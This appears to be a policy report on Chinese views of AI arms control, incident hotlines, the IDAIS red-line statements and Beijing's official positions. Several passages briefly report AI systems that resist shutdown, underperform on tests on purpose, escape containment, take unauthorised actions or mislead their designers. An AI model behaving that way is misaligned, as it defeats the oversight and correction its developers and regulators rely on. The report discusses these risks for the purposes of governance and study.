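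Some of his other suggestions need no verification because each country could carry them out alone. Each could review the safety of its nuclear forces, build backup systems, and add switches that shut down faulty AI. Each could also talk to the nuclear powers it knows best, China to Pakistan and the United States to India. He also proposes that the two countries cooperate on popular culture about AI and nuclear war, since China has few films on nuclear subjects.

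### What the Chinese and Europeans discussed

CISS's four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025 produced less specific proposals. Its partner was the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The experts worked through one scenario at sea and one on land.

Tsinghua CISS lists flawed training data among the possible reasons a military decision-support system might misidentify a civilian vessel at sea. For example, a system trained mostly on large merchant ships might mistake a cluster of fishing boats for a naval formation. CISS adds that agencies and countries have no standard procedure for communicating after such an incident. A commander who doubted the result would need to reach the other country's coast guard quickly and might not know whom to call.

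The land scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone. If such a weapon kills people nobody meant to attack, the fault may lie with the algorithm, the operator or the officials responsible for overseeing the decision. The experts wanted to make clear who is accountable in each case. They also separated the problems engineers can reduce through design standards from those armies have to manage through operating rules. For instance, engineers can make a system show how uncertain it is, but a commander has to order soldiers to hold fire when the uncertainty is high.

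The experts recommended building confidence in phases. States would first deal with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and learn how the other side approaches them. They would exchange information about vulnerabilities and serious incidents so that they could respond in time. The experts also recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgment. Armies would lose some speed, which is one of the main reasons to buy the software. The experts did not say how long a pause should last or how to verify it.

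CISS presents these conclusions as the group's, so readers cannot tell which measures the Chinese experts pushed for and which they merely tolerated. Chinese experts can also agree more easily with Europeans than with Americans, because China's army does not regard European forces as its main rival.

### Would anyone answer the hotline?

Communication about incidents is the most common proposal in all these talks, and American experts like it too. In October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). At the same event, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. The incident channel the governments agreed to in September fits this modest approach. Lonergan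 regards it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it restrains neither country's AI and includes no verification or enforcement.

But a crisis line only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a crisis line. The Pentagon said Wei declined the call, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

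Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University uses this case to question the value of hotlines with China. In *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), written with Alison McFarland, she blames a rigid hierarchy in which junior officers cannot act on their own initiative. According to AsiaOne, she writes that no Chinese official wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

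Michael Green, who advised President George W. Bush on Asia, instead says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that China's military "has never been interested in these channels". He says this is because China is wary of steps that might make behaviour it considers provocative seem normal. If American ships and aircraft can operate near China with less risk of a crisis, they may come more often.

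The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is right. If officers are afraid to speak without permission, governments could simplify the messages and approve them in advance. If Beijing wants the Americans to feel the danger, these changes will not help.

The Chinese proposals mostly address the fear of speaking in a crisis. Qi's narrow channel for clarifying AI anomalies would leave the question of blame for later. Blame was hard to avoid in the balloon call because it concerned an American decision to shoot. Jiang's hotline would let a government report that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that an operation is under investigation admits very little, and an official might be able to send that message before the leadership had agreed on anything more. Xiao's emergency contact points could build a habit of communication before a crisis.

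Yet none of these authors proposes letting a duty officer reply without a superior's approval. If Freeman is right that a response can take days, the channel will be too slow for the emergencies it is meant to handle. Dong's plan for suspected fakes allows only a few hours, and Jiang worries that automated cyber systems could retaliate against each other before people can intervene.

A quick answer would also have to be believable. Participants in another series of US-China talks, whose American members included the retired general Jack Shanahan, tested this with an exercise in which a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. They concluded that nobody would accept that explanation in a tense moment unless the military responsible had already done serious work on safety standards and openness, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for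 US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The group therefore began drafting standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. A former senior American official in the talks doubted that China would let American investigators examine a Chinese accident.

Jiang's May brief includes a possible way round this. He suggests handling incidents with unmanned equipment under procedures like those of the International Civil Aviation Organization. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation, and the countries that built or registered the aircraft may send representatives. A military version would let foreign experts follow an inquiry into a Chinese drone incident, which would come closer to inspection than anything else Chinese participants in these talks have proposed. Jiang mentions the model only in passing and does not say whether Beijing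 would admit foreign experts.

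## What AI researchers and surveys say about frontier limits

Chinese security scholars in the unofficial talks focus on weapons and accidents, and none of their proposals would limit the capabilities of frontier models. But since October 2023, some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) that include proposals to bar developers from building certain systems.

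Four scientists convened the first dialogue: Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Yao signed all five statements, and several other Chinese signatories appear more than once, so the statements are better read as the developing views of one small group than as five independent endorsements.

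### Five statements from 2023 to 2026

The first meeting took place near Oxford. Besides Yao and Zhang, the Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine the developers of frontier models. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it, but the signatories did not yet say what the red lines were.

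CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in both languages, and the Chinese is firmer in two places. The English says AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese says it *will* (将). The English also calls for developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", both during training and before release, that their most advanced models will not cross a red line. The Chinese adds that they must do this to get the regulators' approval, which comes close to a licence. In their remarks to the press, however, Bengio and Russell spoke about conditions that developers must meet before building anything, while Zhang called for investment in safety research and Yao for working together.

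The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied the missing list. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or upgrade itself, unless people expressly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
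- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these lines limit development because they concern what a system is *able* to do. A developer can cross one by building the system, even if nobody ever uses it. The first line, which applies to AI that creates new AI of similar or greater ability, also leaves a good deal of room, because a company could still use its models to help design their successors as long as people approved and took part.

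The signatories asked governments to register training runs as well as models above certain thresholds. An international audit would determine whether each country's rules met a global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. Outsiders could then judge China's regulations, though not necessarily enter its data centres. Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed, as did Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers, who had good reason to describe the meeting warmly, wrote in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

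Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng signed the most detailed of the texts, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), in Venice that September. Under its proposals, a developer would have to submit a *safety case* before releasing a model above a set threshold. A safety case is a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. In the longer term, states would create an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks".

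The Venice text also calls for research into ways for one country to check another's declarations of large training runs, such as independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Chinese security writers have published very little about such checks, so the Chinese signatures are a rare public sign of support for the idea. The Chinese signatories supported funding the research, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to install the devices.

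The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, verifiable red lines for AI behaviour with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and research into systems that are safe by design. The names listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, as well as Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps to set China's AI standards.

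Yao and Zhang signed another statement in London in April 2026, on misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, under a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delays might be temporary, to give defenders time to fix weaknesses.

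The London group also wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test frontier models, which China could accept without admitting foreign inspectors. The English text describes this capacity as "domestic", while the Chinese text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) uses 自主, which can also mean "independent".

### Red lines are not a pause

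| Dialogue | What the limits apply to | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Systems that cross red lines, not yet defined | Shutdown of the system and all copies |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five named abilities and behaviours | Loss of access to world markets for countries with inadequate rules |
| Venice, September 2024 | Models that approach or cross the Beijing lines | Expert approval before further training, and later a regime to prevent dangerous models |
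| Shanghai, July 2025 | Actions that an AI must never take | Mandatory evaluations and international verification |
| London, April 2026 | Models with dangerous cyber capabilities | Legally required delay before release |

The texts from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London do not call for a general pause or a fixed ceiling on computing power, and neither is among the three Shanghai demands. The thresholds in the Beijing text require developers to report large training runs but not to cancel them. Developers may continue as long as they can show that their systems are safe.

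How much the Venice rules would slow AI developers depends on the standard of proof. The Venice signatories wrote that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee safety. If regulators took this seriously and nobody could produce a convincing safety case, the rules would in practice halt the most advanced models, whereas accepting a standard set of tests would delay a well-run company by a few weeks. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both sign in good conscience.

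According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. A developer's own safety case would not be enough to lift this ban. A count of Chinese support for a halt should separate the letter's signatories from those of the IDAIS statements. It should also exclude the one-sentence declaration of May 2023, signed by Zeng Yi and other Chinese experts, which makes reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but does not propose any limit.

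These individuals' support is also weaker evidence of their institutions' positions than their job titles suggest. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin sit on the steering committee of a joint agenda for safety research, *Singapore Consensus 2026*. *Singapore Consensus 2026* states that contributors' views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The same caution makes sense for IDAIS. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines in Beijing, and his company went on building more capable models.

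The signatures show that prominent people in China can publicly support international limits on frontier AI without losing their positions. Yao first signed in 2023. In June 2026 he was still dean of two parts of Tsinghua, and the university reported his latest signature as good news in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Zhang went further in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), saying that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements in forming their policies. He is a founder of the series, however, so he is not a neutral source.

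### What survived in the government-backed network

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, involves several of the same people. Singer and colleagues identify Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable figures in building it. After Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. The resulting association is a network, which let the government avoid choosing between them. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. At its launch it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

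Singer and colleagues think China's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. Yao told the country's main AI conference, held in Shanghai in 2024, that AI could become a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

The government's reasons for backing the network are probably different. Singer and colleagues attribute its support mainly to a wish to join global discussions, since the association lets China be represented alongside the other safety institutes without imposing requirements on Chinese developers. The name also suggests a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. One surprising member is a centre under the industry ministry that coordinates the national semiconductor association and has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it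 may be there to advocate for development.

In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls this the first confirmation of government support by an official. Huo's statement does not establish why Beijing backs the association.

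The document that the association presented in Paris repeats some of the scientists' ideas and changes others. The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to have the means to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", while the association wants the international community to be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The document also repeats the Venice proposals for scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, although its Chinese text mentions only early warning, not thresholds.

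The association's six proposals, which have state backing, include shared knowledge and control over distribution. They leave out the regime to prevent dangerous models from being built and most of the checks, including mandatory registration, international audits of national rules and penalties in world markets. Zhang was therefore right that the dialogues had influence, but the omitted parts are the ones that would have burdened China most.

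In July 2025, CAICT released updated voluntary safety commitments at the association's first major event after its launch, and the number of signatories rose from 17 to 22 companies. The companies promise to have safety teams, test their models and prevent risks in "frontier fields". The commitments do not define those risks, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken the last promise.

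### Power to stop a project

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of two expert groups that drafted model AI laws, has made a more direct proposal. He wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. His essay from late 2025, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, cites scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. Any suspension would be temporary and, to prevent abuse, would have to meet strict conditions first. Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

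This would be a real limit on development, but a self-imposed one, and Chinese leaders might hesitate to stop a domestic project while American companies continued theirs. The power could still matter for arms control, because a government that signs a treaty limiting frontier AI needs legal authority to make its own companies comply. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law, and the legislature's recent plans have become vaguer on the subject.

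An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, proposed an international version in November 2025. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The proposal would put the United Nations at the centre, partly because only a few countries take part in existing cross-border tests of frontier models. Countries would jointly restrict AI in sensitive work on missiles and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and share testing tools that give early warning. If a catastrophic risk appeared, emergency protocols could suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of a model.

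Somebody would have to declare the emergency. China and the United States could each veto a suspension of their own projects if the Security Council held that power, and both might refuse to join if a panel of scientists held it. The conference's leaders showed little interest in the question, and according to Concordia AI, the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia follows these discussions closely, but its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so it is also a participant in the debate.

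Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "45-degree law" under which AI capability and safety should rise together, like a diagonal line on a graph of the two. If safety fell behind, developers would have to delay further capability gains, even without an emergency. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a risk framework based partly on this idea. It sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI, and a companion report gives the results of testing 18 models against them. The laboratory can apply the rule to its own models but cannot impose it on other developers such as Alibaba or OpenAI.

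### The case for putting development first

Many Chinese experts do not share the scientists' priorities. Some think extreme risks are too remote to deserve much attention now, some distrust the people who would write the rules, and some worry that limits would harm a developing country.

CAICT makes the most systematic case that loss of control is too remote to be a high priority. Its 58-page report of November 2025 ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rates loss of control over artificial general intelligence as extremely severe, but considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, so it assigns the risk "medium-low priority". Wei and Hu, both of CAICT, had signed the Shanghai statement four months earlier. The two positions are compatible because CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but they show that a signature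 may have little effect on the priorities of the signatory's institution.

CAICT has evidence for concentrating on nearer dangers. When it tested 15 Chinese coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. A regulator with limited staff can act on that today. The ranking's weakness is that it gives a low score to any danger that might arrive with little warning. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, said three months later that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. If he is right, the likelihood of such a danger might rise too quickly for monitoring to help. CAICT could answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that strict rules based on it would definitely have drawbacks.

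In a May 2026 essay summarised in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment or compliance systems that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using safety as an all-purpose reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats.

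Cai supports some limits, such as red lines for AI in nuclear command. She also supports exchanging methods for testing models and cooperating on autonomous systems that escape control. Her support depends on reciprocity, which the Beijing statement might satisfy on paper because the same red lines would apply to every country. But someone would still have to choose the tests, and she wants developing countries to have a say, not just a few technological powers.

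Safety rules conflict most directly with Chinese interests when they apply to open-source models. Many of the world's leading developers of such models are Chinese. The London signatories considered delays especially important for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall them after release. Requiring such delays would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones that keep their best models closed.

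Fu Ying had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, but in February 2025 she challenged Bengio's warnings about open models, according to Singer and colleagues. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness makes problems easier to detect. Detection helps most when someone can still fix the problem, and a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a published model cannot remove it from copies that others already have. Fu's argument is stronger for ordinary defects, which users can fix themselves.

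The broadest objection is that talk of extreme risk serves those who are already ahead. Corvino and Li (2024) note in *Survey* that some observers see Western "AI doomerism" as a preoccupation of rich countries and perhaps even an attempt to hold back the Global South. China presents itself as an ally of the Global South on AI. The suspicion also fits Su and Jia's comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

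This objection is stronger against a worldwide pause, which would keep the leading country in front, than against a ceiling somewhat above today's best models, which would stop the leader first and let others catch up. A Chinese official who wants to close the gap with the United States has good reason to reject a pause but might see some advantage in a ceiling, if American companies had to obey it too and China could still get enough chips to reach it. Someone who expects China to overtake the United States would object to both.

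Singer and colleagues describe economic growth as the leadership's immediate priority, especially after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Even before then, the final version of the 2023 rules on generative AI was less restrictive than the draft. Experts who doubt that current methods will lead to general intelligence, as Lu did in the Brookings talks, have even less reason to put growth at risk.

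### What students thought in 2024

Corvino and Li asked some of these questions in an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates reach influential positions. The researchers recruited through "Treehole", online forums that only current students can use, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. About 60 per cent of respondents were men, which matched the researchers' estimate of the share of men at the two universities.

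| Statement or question | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world should pause the development of large-scale AI for at least six months | 35.2 | 43.3 | 21 |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7 | 60.7 | 13.6 |
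| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3 | 63.7 | 19.0 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 32.6 | 17.5 |

The students overwhelmingly wanted regulation, but more of them opposed a pause than supported one. An earlier Chinese survey by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI found a similar gap. Nearly 91 per cent of its respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. Only 27.4 per cent supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and another 5.65 per cent a pause in all research on large models. If those two groups did not overlap, about a third favoured some kind of pause, close to the students' 35 per cent.

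Americans were more willing to support a pause. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 58 to 61 per cent supported pausing certain kinds of AI development, depending on the question's wording, and 51 per cent supported a pause in another survey that year. The comparison is rough because the Americans were adults of all ages and answered about a year earlier, soon after a widely publicised open letter called for a pause.

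The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a student could think AI is unlikely to end humanity and still consider extinction the worst thing it might cause.

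A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. These students chose to take part, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the results do not describe China as a whole. Respondents also gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have discouraged frank answers. Corvino and Li were most concerned about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with the government's known preferences. The pause question was less openly political, so the students may have answered it more freely.

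The survey is dated, since the students answered it nine months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared and more than two years before Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in controlled tests. Dong cites those actions as a sign of how hard such systems are to control. DeepSeek-R1's release could have made students more confident about Chinese AI and less willing to pause, while the test results could have made them more worried.

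Even an up-to-date poll would be a poor guide to what Beijing will sign, because China's leaders do not need voters' approval for a treaty. Public support for regulation makes it easier to impose rules on Chinese companies, but it does not show what concessions people would accept in a deal with a rival. Corvino and Li did not ask whether China should stop training its largest models if the United States did the same, or whether it should let foreign inspectors verify that it had stopped.

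## What Beijing has signed, refused and proposed

China's leaders need not follow the advice of scholars or scientists, so the best check on expert writing is what the government has done. Its positions since 2021 appear in papers submitted to the United Nations, speeches, joint statements and summit announcements, which deserve different weight. Beijing risks some of its reputation when it endorses a text with other governments, but it can revise its own policy papers at any time. An American official's account of what Xi agreed to in a closed meeting does not commit China unless Beijing confirms it.

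### Papers and pledges, 2021 to 2025

On 13 December 2021 China submitted what its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called its first proposal for regulating military AI, Xinhua (2021) reported. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls on countries, and major powers in particular, to stop seeking absolute military advantage. It also calls on them to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and to try to ensure that a person can suspend them at any time. The ministry did not list these systems.

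Two of the ministry's requests come close to a real restriction. It asks countries to show more self-restraint in AI research and development, and to avoid using technologies prematurely if the consequences could be serious. But it proposes no ban or inspections, leaves each government to judge its own restraint, and assumes that countries will go on developing advanced weapons.

The next year, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) went further and proposed a legal instrument against "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, a class so narrow that it includes almost no weapons an army would want. The paper argued that a general prohibition could undermine legitimate defence, because a weapon may be autonomous at one stage of an attack, such as observation, without being indiscriminate.

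For the "acceptable" weapons, each country would choose its own safeguards and how to apply them. An army with an AI-controlled air-defence gun, for example, would set its own tests and training, and no foreign government would have a right to see the results. China suggested that countries instead compare their experience through case studies and scenario workshops.

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum, and China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within days (China, 2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is mostly about civilian AI, and its only sentence on military uses repeats the call for prudence. Two other passages matter more for limits on frontier AI. One says that every country should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and the other opposes disrupting the AI supply chain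 through "unilateral coercive measures". A limit that applied to everyone might be compatible with equal rights, but one that allowed larger models for American companies than for Chinese companies would not be.

Beijing also supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, but has not specified what powers it should have. In November 2023 China joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of principles from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain.

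In November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI traces the statement to official talks between the two governments that May. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing, since there is no sign that either leader wanted to let a machine make that decision.

China's arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 was the first with a chapter on emerging fields such as space, cyberspace and AI, according to Jiang. He takes this as a sign that China wants a more active role in arms control. On military AI, the government repeats its call for human control and promises to stay out of an arms race. It also calls for procedures to control quality and respond to risks.

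In the white paper's newest material on AI, the government warns that the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses is becoming more dangerous. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI, although Xi had endorsed human control of nuclear weapons a year earlier. Concordia AI cautions against reading much into this omission. Chinese government bodies have discussed nuclear and biological risks from AI elsewhere, and the drafters may have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had co-hosted.

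### The declaration China would not sign

In 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible use of military AI. Thirty-five signed its declaration, but China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China had endorsed the call to action from the first summit in this series, in The Hague in 2023, but not the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024.

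Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to A Coruña. In the department's account of the summit, Li called for human control of weapons and a larger role for the United Nations, and said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces in line with its security needs and worldwide military trends. The account, as Geopolitechs presents it, includes no reason for China's refusal to sign.

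Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, did offer reasons. These are one journalist's interpretation, but a reporter at a Party newspaper is unlikely to publish an explanation that embarrasses the government.

Part of Jin's explanation applies to both powers. Military AI involves defence secrets, so compliance with any rule is extremely difficult to verify, and each country fears that it would comply while its rival cheated. Jin adds that technology changes much faster than diplomats can write rules, and that the declaration's general principles would do little about concrete dangers such as misjudgments on the battlefield.

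Jin's other reasons are specific to China. Jin writes that China is catching up quickly in military AI and wants to remain free to develop and deploy it. Beijing also distrusts vague phrases such as "responsible use", fears that the declaration would entrench Western dominance, and sees nothing in it to offset the advantage of countries that started early.

Difficulty with verification cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 nuclear statement is just as hard to verify and Xi endorsed it. The difference is probably that China gives up little by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches, while rules for military AI in general could affect many systems that its army is building.

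Jin's complaints also seem to conflict, since a declaration too vague to bind anyone should not constrain China's army. They can both be true if the danger is political, because a rival can more easily accuse China of breaking a vague promise than a precise one.

Jin is less charitable about American motives, arguing that Washington refused because it wants to keep its technological lead and freedom of action. If the leading country refuses to sign so it can stay ahead and the other refuses so it can catch up, neither has a reason to sign, whoever is ahead. An agreement would need to offer both something else, such as protection from accidents.

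On 11 March the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised the US military for seeking unrestricted use of AI and warned of a disaster like the one in *The Terminator*. The ministry's English version of his answer, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, includes a promise that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", but in the Chinese version he said only that people should lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. The Foreign Ministry had already made the stronger statement in 2021, so the difference does not reveal a change of policy. But foreign readers who rely on the English version may think the defence ministry promised more than it told its domestic audience.

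### Talks without a published agenda

The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the May 2026 agreement on an AI dialogue without giving details of what the talks would cover. According to Concordia AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from nonstate actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

China had not officially confirmed that timetable, and the two governments apparently missed it. On 3 September, almost 16 weeks after the summit, Xiao still described the dialogue as a future event.

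The purpose Bessent described, keeping the most powerful models from criminals and terrorists, could mean restricting the release of open-weight models. This would fall heavily on Chinese developers, and Beijing's 2023 initiative favours making AI available on open-source terms. China can agree that terrorists should not misuse AI without agreeing to that restriction. Before the summit, Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, had described the subject more broadly, urging the two countries to compete on safety and "check brakes before setting off".

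### Official warnings about losing control

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Safety was one of the speech's four main parts, according to Xiao. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

That phrase appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding Chinese support. The collection does show that concern about loss of control has reached the top of the government. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition" in January 2025, and China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that people must be able to press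 a stop button at critical moments. But none of the officials MIRI quotes proposes a ceiling on frontier models or a pause in building them.

TC260, the committee that sets China's main cybersecurity and AI standards, issued a more technical warning in September 2026. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The committee writes that people may not be able to anticipate or control the speed and direction of this process.

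TC260 also lists deception and disobedience as risks, and describes industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests, or escaped the environments meant to contain them. Ten months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Beijing may not have changed its position, since TC260 and CAICT are different bodies, but an official standards committee now discusses loss of control as a present trend.

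In the passage that MIRI quotes, TC260 asks for "attention and vigilance". The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had gone much further and asked for a red line against AI that improves itself without human approval and help. TC260 can turn a concern into tests for Chinese developers, but it does not make foreign policy, and its warning contains no offer to another country.

### What the autumn summits produced

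On 24 September, the day Xi arrived in the United States, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) included suggestions from two CISS researchers. Sun wanted the governments to name responsible departments, set up regular channels, and settle which incidents they must report to each other. Zhou Bo suggested a mechanism for handling AI crises, with clear conditions for making contact.

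Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Washington, like Ambassador Xie, announced the incident channel and the official dialogue after the visit. Each government described the channel to its own audience, so the evidence for the agreement comes from both sides.

The results of the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, are less clear because the accounts differ in strength:

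- **Trump** said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- **China's account**, also according to Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- **Bessent** said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

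The Chinese wording is nearly identical to a line in Xi's July speech and concerns AI in general. Bessent's version would be much stricter, because it would apply to every military decision made with AI, including the choice of targets. A loitering munition that picks its own target might break such a rule if nobody approved the attack. Beijing may have agreed to Bessent's version during the talks, but the Chinese account includes only the general principle.

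### Geneva, 21 November 2026

In the same week, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide by consensus what to do about autonomous weapons. Before the meeting, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

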